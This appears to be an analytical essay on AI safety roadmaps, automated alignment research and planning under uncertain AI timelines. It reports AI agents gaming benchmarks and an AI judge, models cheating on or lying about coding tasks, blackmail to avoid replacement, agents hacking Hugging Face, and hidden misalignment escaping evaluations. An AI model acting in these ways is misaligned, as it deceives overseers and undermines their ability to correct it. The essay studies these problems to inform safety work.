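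The planners' record also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because being good at forecasting what AI can do doesn't seem to make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the years to 2026. AI as Normal Technology calls his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but says that those about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

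Mowshowitz replies that sufficiently advanced AI would soon overcome the obstacles to its own adoption. This won't persuade anyone who shares Lee's doubts, since it assumes the abilities they dispute. His better reply is that most of Plan A's advice still stands if the economy changes more slowly than Plan A predicts, because the advice is meant to prevent a loss of control.

Slow adoption is also little protection against the worst dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. A misaligned AI inside the company that built it doesn't have to wait either. AI companies adopt their own products faster than anyone, as the rise in Anthropic's AI-written code shows, so slow adoption in hospitals and law firms is weak evidence about the risk inside an AI company.

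Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would change their conclusion, because the obstacles lie in the outside world. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also argues that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence. But in September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added a footnote saying that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI became able to improve itself. That admission has become more important since METR found signs that AI was already speeding up research.

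If capability turns into power slowly, a lead of a few months is worth much less, and governments have less reason to race or to accept a burdensome treaty. Plan A depends on rapid growth, which might not arrive in time. Economic triggers would also be unreliable, because unemployment could stay far below Buterin's 25% while AI became dangerous inside the companies developing it.

### Resilience

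Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend paying people who report software flaws, helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their defences with AI, and screening synthetic biology orders more carefully. These measures help whether or not AI is behind an attack. Restricting access to AI, by contrast, depends on a single chokepoint, and they expect governments to keep adding restrictions as each one stops working.

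Their best example is software that searches for security flaws automatically. Such tools have been far better than people at parts of this job for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them to find and fix flaws, which made computers safer. The authors admit that resilience is demanding for governments, which would have to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies. They think politicians favor restrictions partly because those are easier to impose.

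This is a good answer to attackers who have much the same tools as defenders, if the society they attack can recover, but a poor one to an AI far more capable than the people defending against it. Mowshowitz thinks a similar programme that Buterin supports is worth doing but insufficient if superintelligence arrives. Still, the two approaches are more compatible than one would expect from the argument between their supporters. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release can give defenders useful time, and Buterin recommends defensive work because it makes sense whichever side is right about AI.

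Each of the eight assumptions could turn out to be wrong, and some would be much easier to refute than others:

| Assumption | Plans that depend on it | Evidence in late 2026 | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods continue | Google DeepMind's, Hobbhahn's | Fast progress with the same broad methods | Much more compute with little gain, or a different method taking the lead |
| No ceiling at human level | Superalignment, all plans for handoff | Strong in mathematics and games | AI levelling off at expert level in field after field |
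| Dates uncertain, perhaps soon | Google DeepMind's | Some forecasts for 2027, with wide disagreement | Forecasters with good records agreeing on a distant date |
| AI speeds up AI research | *AI 2027*, Plan C | Progress about twice as fast at one company, with the cause disputed | The old pace returning while AI does most of the research |
| Gradual progress | Google DeepMind's, the pauses in Plans A and C | Mostly favourable, with some models above the trend | A model going from harmless to dangerous in one ordinary step |
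| Dangerous AI needs many chips | Plan A, MIRI's treaty | Leaders use huge data centres, but a given ability gets cheaper | A small group matching the leaders with a few hundred chips |
| AI is useful for safety before it is uncontrollable | Karnofsky's, Superalignment, Plans A and C | Mixed: strong engineering and hacking, weaker open-ended research | An AI escaping control while still unable to do good safety research |
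| Capability quickly brings power | Plan A's economic forecast, arguments for racing | Weak outside AI companies | AI able to do most office work for years with little effect on growth |

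## Can alignment research succeed in the time the roadmaps allow?

Safety researchers would have a few months under Plan C and about ten years under Plan A, and both plans rely on AI to do much of the research. Whether either period is long enough depends on three claims that roadmaps tend not to separate: that alignment is solvable with enough time, that AI can do much of the work, and that people can tell good AI-produced safety research from bad.

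A shutdown depends mostly on alignment being solvable, since people could do the research themselves over decades. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* requires a solution only for AI about as capable as a human expert, but its auditors have to be able to recognise a misaligned model. OpenAI's Superalignment plan, Plan A and Plan C require all three claims to be true, and Plan C requires this within months.

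Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people can leave aligning superintelligence to an AI. He says they only have to build one that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. If people could in principle solve the problem, so could that AI. This makes people's work much easier, but the plan depends on whether their trust is justified.

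### Is there a solution to find?

Some critics doubt that alignment can be solved once and for all. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points to results in computer science showing that no general procedure can verify how every sufficiently complex program will behave. He adds that human values differ and change, partly because of AI itself, so developers have no fixed set of values to aim for.

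The mathematical results don't rule out the roadmaps. Großmann accepts that they describe the worst case, and a developer needs good evidence about one system, not a method that works for every possible program. His point about scale is harder to answer. Suppose AI systems take a billion important actions a day and one in a trillion causes a catastrophe. The first catastrophe would then come after about three years on average. So no plan can end when researchers declare alignment solved. Somebody has to keep looking for failures, and the plans that end in a handoff would give that job to AI.

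Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable but finds the idea of solving it in three months absurd. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up for 80,000 Hours, he says that a smart AI with bad goals might hide them until it no longer had to, so developers can't rely on seeing each failure and fixing it. The way AI works may also change several times on the way to superintelligence. If developers have to stop and retrain a model each time, the delays add up to much more than a few months.

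He doubts that people could finish in a decade without AI help, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could finish in a few years. He thinks a well-executed Plan A would probably provide enough time, though overall he expects the world to run out of time.

### What six months of AI help is worth

By Amdahl's law, a billion AI researchers don't make research a billion times faster. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

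speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI does 80% of the work 20 times as fast. A 100-day project would then take 24 days, 20 for the work AI can't speed up and 4 for the rest, so research would go about 4.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would leave those 20 days, which limits the speed-up to 5 times.

At 4.2 times the old speed, a six-month pause is worth about two years of ordinary research and a ten-year slowdown is worth 42.

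| Share of work AI speeds up | Factor | Overall speed-up | Six-month pause is worth | Ten-year slowdown is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20x | 4.2x | 2.1 years | 42 years |
| 80% | 100x | 4.8x | 2.4 years | 48 years |
| 95% | 20x | 10x | 5.1 years | 103 years |
| 95% | 100x | 17x | 8.4 years | 168 years |
| 99% | 100x | 50x | 25 years | 500 years |

Making the AI five times faster adds only about four months of research to the six-month pause in the first row. Reducing the slow part of the work from 20% to 5% adds three years. Kokotajlo thinks ten years of human research is probably too little, and to fit even that much into six months, AI would have to speed up more than 95% of the work. (The ten-year figures are too generous to Plan A, in which AI doesn't match top experts until the mid-2030s.)

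The only direct estimate of how much AI helps alignment research comes from an old, informal poll. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Leike's fellow alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which suggests that AI was making their teams at most a third more productive. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the poll suggests the gain was still small in late 2025.

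Much of the delay comes from waiting for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, cites Anthropic's finding that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If people answered instantly, those sessions would finish up to five times sooner. A company short of time will therefore want to remove the human steps. Anthropic's staff already read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its AI monitors flag each week.

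Removing people from those steps would speed up the research, but part of their work there is checking it, so the company would have less reason to believe the results.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the forecast that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. It argues that progress depends mainly on building institutions that can use AI researchers well. If that is right, a company that starts building them only when the pause begins will waste much of it.

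### AI systems that do alignment research

Leike says that by the end of 2025 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, reading most of the transcripts and auditing other models. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude could run whole projects.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a small version of the problem of supervising an AI smarter than oneself. A weak model labels training data for a stronger one, and the goal is for the strong model to perform as well as if all the labels had been correct. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it fully reaches that goal. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

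People gave each agent a general direction to explore, then left the agents to work on their own. Giving them directions sped up the search and kept them from trying the same few ideas. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The team then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, but it still failed to transfer to a realistic model.

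The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question, resubmit everything and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer.

The August experiment had better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set Claude to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattering the user and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure in small open models. People chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules, and the agents read the literature, invented methods and trained the models. This time, starting the agents from an experienced researcher's idea made no difference.

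The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. They also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases they reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Anthropic compares Claude's 85% on deception with 20% for human safety researchers, which makes the difference look larger than it is. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The human figure is an average over six people's proposals, whereas Claude could try more than 150 methods and keep the best. The people also had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results.

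The methods may also have harmed the models' general abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly did so, but their check could miss a moderate loss. Scores on a test of following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single fall was statistically significant, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

In the most realistic test, a weaker AI tried to align a stronger one, which is what Plans A and C ultimately need. The stronger model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly weaker, tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best solution reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released.

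However, the two models are only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the pace of August 2026. The researchers also judged Claude Sonnet 5 by the same audit score it was trying to raise, and they didn't test whether the improvement would survive much more training.

All of these tasks came with a score. The title of another version of the August paper reflects this limit: *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Agents can do much worse when the score is a poor substitute for the goal. When researchers asked a team of Claude agents to gather evidence for a blog post, with another AI as judge, the agents soon noticed that the judge's scores varied by chance. They kept resubmitting the same text, hoping for a higher one, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed.

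Even with better scores, alignment research would still need slow experiments. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an AI works for days at a time. Their five agents could test about 150 methods within two days because each method took half an hour to train. If each trial took three days, the same search for one kind of failure would take three months, half of a six-month pause. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

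### How aligned are the strongest models?

Leike is optimistic mainly because models became better aligned during 2025 even as they became more capable. Early that year, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests and OpenAI's o3 often lied. By November, AI auditors that try to provoke bad behaviour were finding far less of it in Claude Opus 4.5. Simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. Leike says a worried internal memo he wrote earlier in the year didn't age well.

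Later models still behave badly under pressure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such tasks 29% of the time. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Großmann, the agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but carried on, and one noted that its peers were doing it.

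Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, notes in *An Alien Mind* that the agents in that incident respected one boundary, against manipulating people, but violated the spirit of other values they had learned. He blames their training, which works well in typical situations but depends on the model applying its lessons to unfamiliar ones. He considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of the models' intelligence.

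The tests may also miss some misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A falling rate of bad behaviour in audits is therefore good evidence about the failures that auditors know how to provoke, but weak evidence about an AI that conceals its misalignment, which is the case Kokotajlo worries about.

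### Who can check the research?

Bowkis and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could end in disaster even if the AIs doing it aren't scheming. A developer wants the research to produce a reliable estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming. No safe experiment measures this directly, because a direct test would mean giving a dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to use indirect tests and then judge what the results mean.

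People often judge such questions badly. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. Alignment researchers might discover a similar mistake only after deploying the AI.

Even correct studies can mislead if people combine them wrongly. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is an even chance that its next model is scheming. AI researchers then produce ten reassuring studies, each of which halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and this theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the theory is wrong, the studies provide no evidence about scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 5% overall, about 50 times as high.

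A thousand more studies based on the same theory would leave it at 5%. This is a deeper problem than the one in the speed-up formula, because here the extra AI labour gets done but adds almost nothing. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions because they had the same training.

AI mistakes may also be harder to notice than human ones. Training rewards research that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Some will be strange, like one that Bowkis and colleagues imagine, where an agent puts its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and the model under test can see from the name that it is being tested.

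The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he recommends starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI could do a huge amount of this research, and the results would help people safely automate the conceptual work. He is also encouraged that difficulty checking AI's work slows capabilities research too, which gives companies a commercial reason to fix the problem.

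This is only limited reassurance, because a capabilities researcher can run a benchmark to see whether a model has improved, while an alignment researcher can measure only proxies for alignment. Companies could become very good at checking capabilities research and remain bad at checking alignment research.

Leike suggests that AI researchers could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting results until people were confident in them. He says that decisions requiring research taste take up very little of his team's time. A reader of his post objected that every stage of research involves small judgements, such as what to plot or which pattern to mention, so nobody can pick them out and check them separately. Repetition also won't expose a mistaken shared assumption, because the same mistake will produce the same result every time. Leike concedes that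 Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers, despite concentrating on them.

Developers could at least measure how good the checking is. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. A company could run this test long before any pause. If reviewers missed half the planted errors, the company would know it wasn't ready to rely on AI-produced research, however fast that research was going.

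### Wrong answers and slow philosophy

Nate Soares thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that people are unlikely to listen to it. Soares expects alignment research done with AI's help to reach wrong answers. The way developers train AI gives this expectation some support. If they reward research that people approve of, the AIs doing the research may rarely recommend abandoning the project.

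The best reply is that the people checking the research don't all have to want the same answer. Plan A would make the research public, so sceptics at MIRI could look for flaws that a company's own staff would rather not find. But the sceptics would face the same difficulty with fuzzy questions, and a government would still have to believe them over the companies.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries instead that even an aligned AI might speed up the building of more powerful AI much more than it speeds up philosophy, including the thinking needed to decide what is safe and worth wanting. If AI made 95% of capabilities research 20 times as fast but did the same for only half of philosophical work, capabilities research overall would go about ten times as fast and philosophy less than twice as fast. Pachocki likewise finds that the skills easiest to measure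 generally improve fastest.

One critic answered Dai that people fight over limited resources, not because philosophy has made too little progress since the Greeks. Dai replied that ideologies such as nationalism cause wars too. That exchange settles little about AI. Carlsmith argues, more relevantly, that ordinary science also requires conceptual thinking, so the market will push companies to make AI good at it. But scientists can correct their concepts by experiment, which isn't possible in much of philosophy.

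Unlike faster research, a slowdown helps with Dai's problem by holding back capabilities while slower work such as philosophy catches up. But with these numbers, a six-month pause would allow less than one year's worth of philosophical work.

### Would alignment improve anyway?

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok expects alignment to keep improving even if AI development doesn't slow down, because customers want products that follow instructions. He also questions how much researchers could have learned about making Claude Mythos safe if the world had paused AI in 2023, since they would have had only much weaker models to study.

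His question is a good argument against pausing too early. Thomas Larsen replied that under Plan A, the pause would begin only after AI reaches top-expert level. Both think researchers learn more from more capable models, but they disagree about whether development should pause for that research.

The argument from customer demand works best for failures that customers can see. A company that pays for a coding tool will complain if the tool cheats on its tests, and the developer will lose money until it fixes the problem. But an AI that hides its goals may be an excellent product for years. Mowshowitz objects more generally to treating a lack of demand as a sign that something is unimportant. When the harm would fall on people outside the sale, neither the buyer nor the seller has enough reason to prevent it.

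Pachocki adds that progress in alignment has usually come alongside progress in AI. Training on human feedback made early AI assistants possible, and reasoning models gave developers a chain of thought to monitor. Such gains can be temporary, as OpenAI is finding with chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring.

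### Hard enough to need the delay, easy enough to finish

Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to require the delay but still solvable before the deal collapses. Mowshowitz accepts this as a fair criticism.

With the same speed-up of 4.2, the ten-year slowdown makes the difference only if alignment needs between about two and 42 years' worth of ordinary research. If it needs less, one company can finish it in a six-month pause, and if it needs more, even the slowdown is too short.

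Someone with no idea how hard alignment is might think it could take anywhere from five weeks to a thousand years of ordinary research, with each tenfold range equally likely. For them, there is about a one-in-three chance that the six-month pause is enough, the same chance that only the slowdown is enough, and the same chance that neither is. The second of these chances is also too optimistic, because the proposal gives the deal only about even odds of surviving ten years intact.

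Better AI researchers don't make the middle range proportionally wider, since they multiply the value of both periods by the same factor. With a speed-up of 17, the slowdown makes the difference if alignment needs between 8 and 168 years of research. The person in the example would still give that a one-in-three chance, but the pause alone becomes more likely to be enough, and the slowdown less likely to be too short.

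Tabarrok would rate alignment as fairly easy, Soares as very hard, and Kokotajlo as somewhere in between. The 2026 experiments support Tabarrok's view for failures that people already know how to measure, because agents reduced all ten of these within days. The experiments provide almost no evidence about hidden failures, which are the main reason for wanting a delay.

The arithmetic also depends on enough research eventually producing an answer that people can recognise as correct. If they can't tell a sound solution from a convincing mistake, more years of AI research may only make them more confident. They would do better to spend the first part of any pause measuring how often they accept flawed solutions.

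Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. That is the right rule for safety, but it makes the plan close to a shutdown. Plan A expresses doubt that a shutdown would last, and by the late 2030s its own version would have to last in a world with thousands of times more computing power.

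## How should anyone plan when the date is so uncertain?

Whether a pause gives alignment researchers enough time depends partly on when it has to begin, and forecasts of that date range from next year to the next century. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, thinks planners should stop trying to settle which forecast is right. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, he recommends holding broad timelines rather than short or long ones, and planning for the whole range.

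### A range instead of a year

Ord forecasts when AI will arrive that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord gives such a wide range mainly because well-informed experts disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly all the others are mistaken. Many experts are also very unsure of their own forecasts. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but in the forecast Ord used, his 80% interval for AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, is known for long timelines, with a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. Their 2023 forecasts overlapped a good deal, and by March 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

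Suppose three experts put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 70%, 30% and 10%. A planner who trusts them equally averages their estimates and gets about 37%. But they may not deserve equal trust. Forecasters who expected slow progress have done worse lately, and Ord wrote before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Both are good reasons to move the distribution earlier but weaker reasons to narrow it, because they are little evidence of how long AI will take to master work outside AI research.

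Ord thinks a single year is a bad summary of such a forecast. Kokotajlo's median at the time was four years away, but he put a 10% chance on less than one year and a 10% chance on more than 25. Most people who heard only the median would assume a range of three to five years. His forecast gave a 28% chance to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

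A range can also resolve some disagreements. The claim that AI could transform the world within a few years is compatible with the claim that it will more likely take ten or twenty, and Ord believes both.

He warns officials not to pick the date they like because the true date is uncertain. If geologists see a 20% chance that a volcano will erupt next year, the mayor of the town below can't assume it won't erupt just because some experts think so. The mayor also can't wait for the experts to agree, since they may not agree until the eruption starts.

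### An urgent project or a slow one

To turn a range of dates into a decision, a researcher has to estimate what each project would be worth in each case. These payoffs are invented:

| Project | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, such as monitoring for today's models | 10 | 2 |
| Slow, such as founding a research field | 0 | 8 |

If p is the chance that AI comes early, the urgent project is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) on average and the slow one is worth 8(1 − p). The urgent project is better when 10p is greater than 6(1 − p), or when p is above 37.5%.

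The planner who averaged the three experts' forecasts has a p just below that threshold, so the slow project has the higher expected payoff, about 5.1 against 4.9. Slightly more trust in the first expert would reverse the result, but the planner would lose very little by choosing wrongly. A better forecast is worth getting only if it might move p a long way across the threshold. The choice depends just as much on the payoffs. If the slow project were worth 16 in the late case instead of 8, the threshold would rise to 58%.

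Ord applied this reasoning to his own career. After publishing a book on existential risk in 2020, he thought there wasn't time for another, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value. For someone who put that chance at 60%, the book would keep only 40%, and it would have to be two and a half times as valuable as a quick project to be worth writing. It could still meet that bar, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

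### A whole field can do both

One person usually has to choose, but a thousand people can divide the work. Suppose returns diminish, so that it takes four times as many people to do twice as much good with either kind of project. With the same payoffs, the best division is:

| Chance that AI comes early | Best choice for one person alone | Best share of the field on urgent work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Slow | 24% |
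| 30% | Slow | 38% |
| 37.5% | Either | 50% |
| 50% | Urgent | 69% |
| 70% | Urgent | 91% |

At 30%, a field that divides itself this way does 27% more good than one in which everyone makes the choice that would be best for someone working alone.

A newcomer's best choice therefore depends on what others in the field are working on. If the chance that AI arrives soon is 30% but 80% of the field already does urgent work, one more person adds about two and a half times as much on a slow project as on an urgent one. Even at 50%, they add a third more on the slow project. Someone who expects AI soon can therefore still have good reason to choose slow work.

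A field hedges when it gives early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then, but it is betting if it neglects the later dates. Ord thinks governments, universities and charities hedge far too little. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge heavily and may have started to bet, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to know what the whole field is working on.

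### The case for working on early dates

In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Ord argued that people are nearsighted about the future, so research on a distant danger may address the wrong danger or a kind of AI that nobody builds. Such research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as research done later. Choosing a better direction for the field, training people and attracting new ones are worth more if done early. Research that has to go through many stages in order also needs an early start, since adding people at the end won't make up the time.

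In 2014, surveys put human-level AI around 2040 to 2050, so Ord recommended spending a decade mostly on building up the field, then doing more direct research. His point about nearsightedness, that it is hard to tell far in advance which work will be useful, has held up well, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was still three years away.

A colleague persuaded him that he had left something out. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that if AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each person's work counts for more. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, it is reasonable to assume that every doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more unit of work is then worth less the larger the total will be, which gives

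value of early-date work / value of late-date work = (chance of early / chance of late) × (relevance of today's work if early / relevance if late) × (total work by the late date / total work by the early date).

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product of the medians is 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

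That calculation assumes that today's work doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, under which adding 1% to the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has already received. The late case had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late-date work was about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two assumptions, and that using a different researcher's estimates might reverse the answer.

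His "soon" meant before 2035, which many planners now call late, so the old numbers can't simply be reused. Ord's one-in-five chance for the next five years gives 0.25 for the first ratio. If the second is still 1.5, early-date work is more valuable whenever the late case will receive more than 2.7 times as much total work as the early case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, fifteen years of work adds up to 5 to 13 times as much as five years of work. Early-date research is then still two to five times as valuable as late-date research, leaving out any growth it might cause.

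Forethought's note compares how much good people can do if AI comes sooner or later, and one of its reasons for taking later dates seriously is that the field will have had time to grow. Money earns returns, researchers train other researchers, and everyone understands the problem better in 2035 than in 2027. If the field grows by 10% to 25% a year, it will be two to six times as large after those eight years. The note also roughly estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition is more likely to leave a few people holding all the power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

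Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can have more influence if transformative AI arrives early, and advises them to concentrate on early dates. Funders should look further ahead, because a field can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year, but might later spend the money on AI systems that do research. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, probably have the most influence if AI takes more than ten years. Each group also has to consider how likely each date is. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, even an experienced researcher would need at least twice as much influence in the 2027 case to justify concentrating on it.

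A popular shortcut is to prepare for early dates now and leave preparation for late dates until later, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. Much of the early-date work is still useful if the date is late, since it trains people who can move on to other problems. But slow projects can't wait. A funder who wants allies in national politics in 2035, for example, may have to help them win state office several years before.

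### If AI arrives in 2035

In his essay for Forethought, Ord also considers how a later date would affect today's plans. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main technology will probably all be the same as now. By 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next. A burst bubble may have ruined today's leading companies. China will have had 13 years under export controls to build its own chip industry, and may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's main supply of chips. Unemployment could be above 10%, and voters might demand restrictions that no politician would propose today.

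A plan that depends on conditions specific to 2026 is therefore worth less than it seems. Ord would put less effort into following AI news and make fewer compromises to please whoever is in power. He would also keep working on ideas that seem politically impossible now. By this reasoning, a treaty that relies on one country's control of chips is fragile. People who know how to verify a treaty would be useful under almost any government.

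### Triggers and defences

A planner can also try to do without the date. Buterin proposes that believers and sceptics agree in advance on triggers for taking a slowdown seriously, such as unemployment above 25%. In the posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Buterin adds that the triggers would help to settle the argument, because the side whose view had fitted events better would have a stronger claim to be heard.

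Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would keep such an agreement, and a promise to be open-minded is easy to break. A law would be stronger if it named a measurable threshold, had an independent body judge whether AI had crossed it, and imposed restrictions automatically. Legislators could still repeal it, but they would have to do so openly, during the emergency it was written for.

A trigger for action can mislead people when it isn't met, even if everyone would honour it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that superintelligence is near. If it is, the agreed signs have a 60% chance of appearing in time, and if it isn't, they have a 5% chance of appearing anyway. If the signs appear, the chance that superintelligence is near rises to 84%. If they don't, sceptics would feel vindicated, but the chance falls only to 15%, half the original estimate.

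Buterin also recommends defensive work that is useful whatever happens with AI, including mathematically proving that software is correct, making hardware secure, defending against pandemics and keeping food supplies reliable.

A project that is useful in every case can still be a poor choice for a group. In the example above, the defensive project is worth 4 whether AI comes early or late, so it looks safer than either alternative. But if half the group takes the urgent project and half takes the slow one, the average is 5 in both cases. All-purpose work should have to beat a mixture of specialised projects, as well as each one separately.

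### Testing a plan in many futures

Other policy fields have long had to plan without reliable probabilities. Researchers at RAND developed a method called *robust decision-making*, which water agencies in the American West have used to prepare for drought. Analysts run a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. They aim for a policy that does acceptably well in almost every simulated future, even if another policy would do better in the most likely one.

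England's Environment Agency plans London's tidal defences in a similar way. It monitors sea level, the state of the flood walls and other indicators, and can bring forward or postpone large works as the readings change. It doesn't have to know today how high the sea will be in 2100, as long as it knows how long a new barrier takes to build and can therefore decide early enough.

AI planners have borrowed more from scenario writing than from this kind of testing. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, drew on Shell's energy scenarios and the climate pathways used by the UN climate panel. It chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding safety agreement. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the think tank discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible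 or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

Ten scenarios are enough to help officials imagine different futures, but testing a policy also requires scenarios that count against it. The think tank left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought futures with misuse mattered more for policy. A government that tested a ban on open models against the remaining scenarios would miss the case in which the ban does needless harm. The think tank also ruled out an arms race over AI that can't automate AI research, which it considered unrealistic, but governments might well race over a technology that turns out to be less powerful than they feared.

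Some parts of the roadmaps would do much better than others in a test like RAND's. Equipment for verifying a treaty costs little compared with what the industry spends, and it is valuable if governments ever want a deal. Total research transparency is riskier, because a government can't make rivals forget a method after publishing it.

### Do ten uncertain steps make a bad plan?

One objection to detailed roadmaps is that a plan with many steps can be unlikely to succeed even if each step is likely to. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A was that too many improbable things had to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that the plan was the best available.

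The 11% is correct only if the steps are independent. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman reproduces Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people who multiply stages often forget to update each probability on the success of the earlier stages. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. But if Trump had passed five stages, he would have been a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, with a chance well above 50% at the sixth.

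The steps of an AI treaty are connected in the same way. Suppose there is a 70% chance that both governments come to fear AI enough to act. Each of ten steps has a 97% chance of success if they do and a 40% chance if they don't. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is about 52%.

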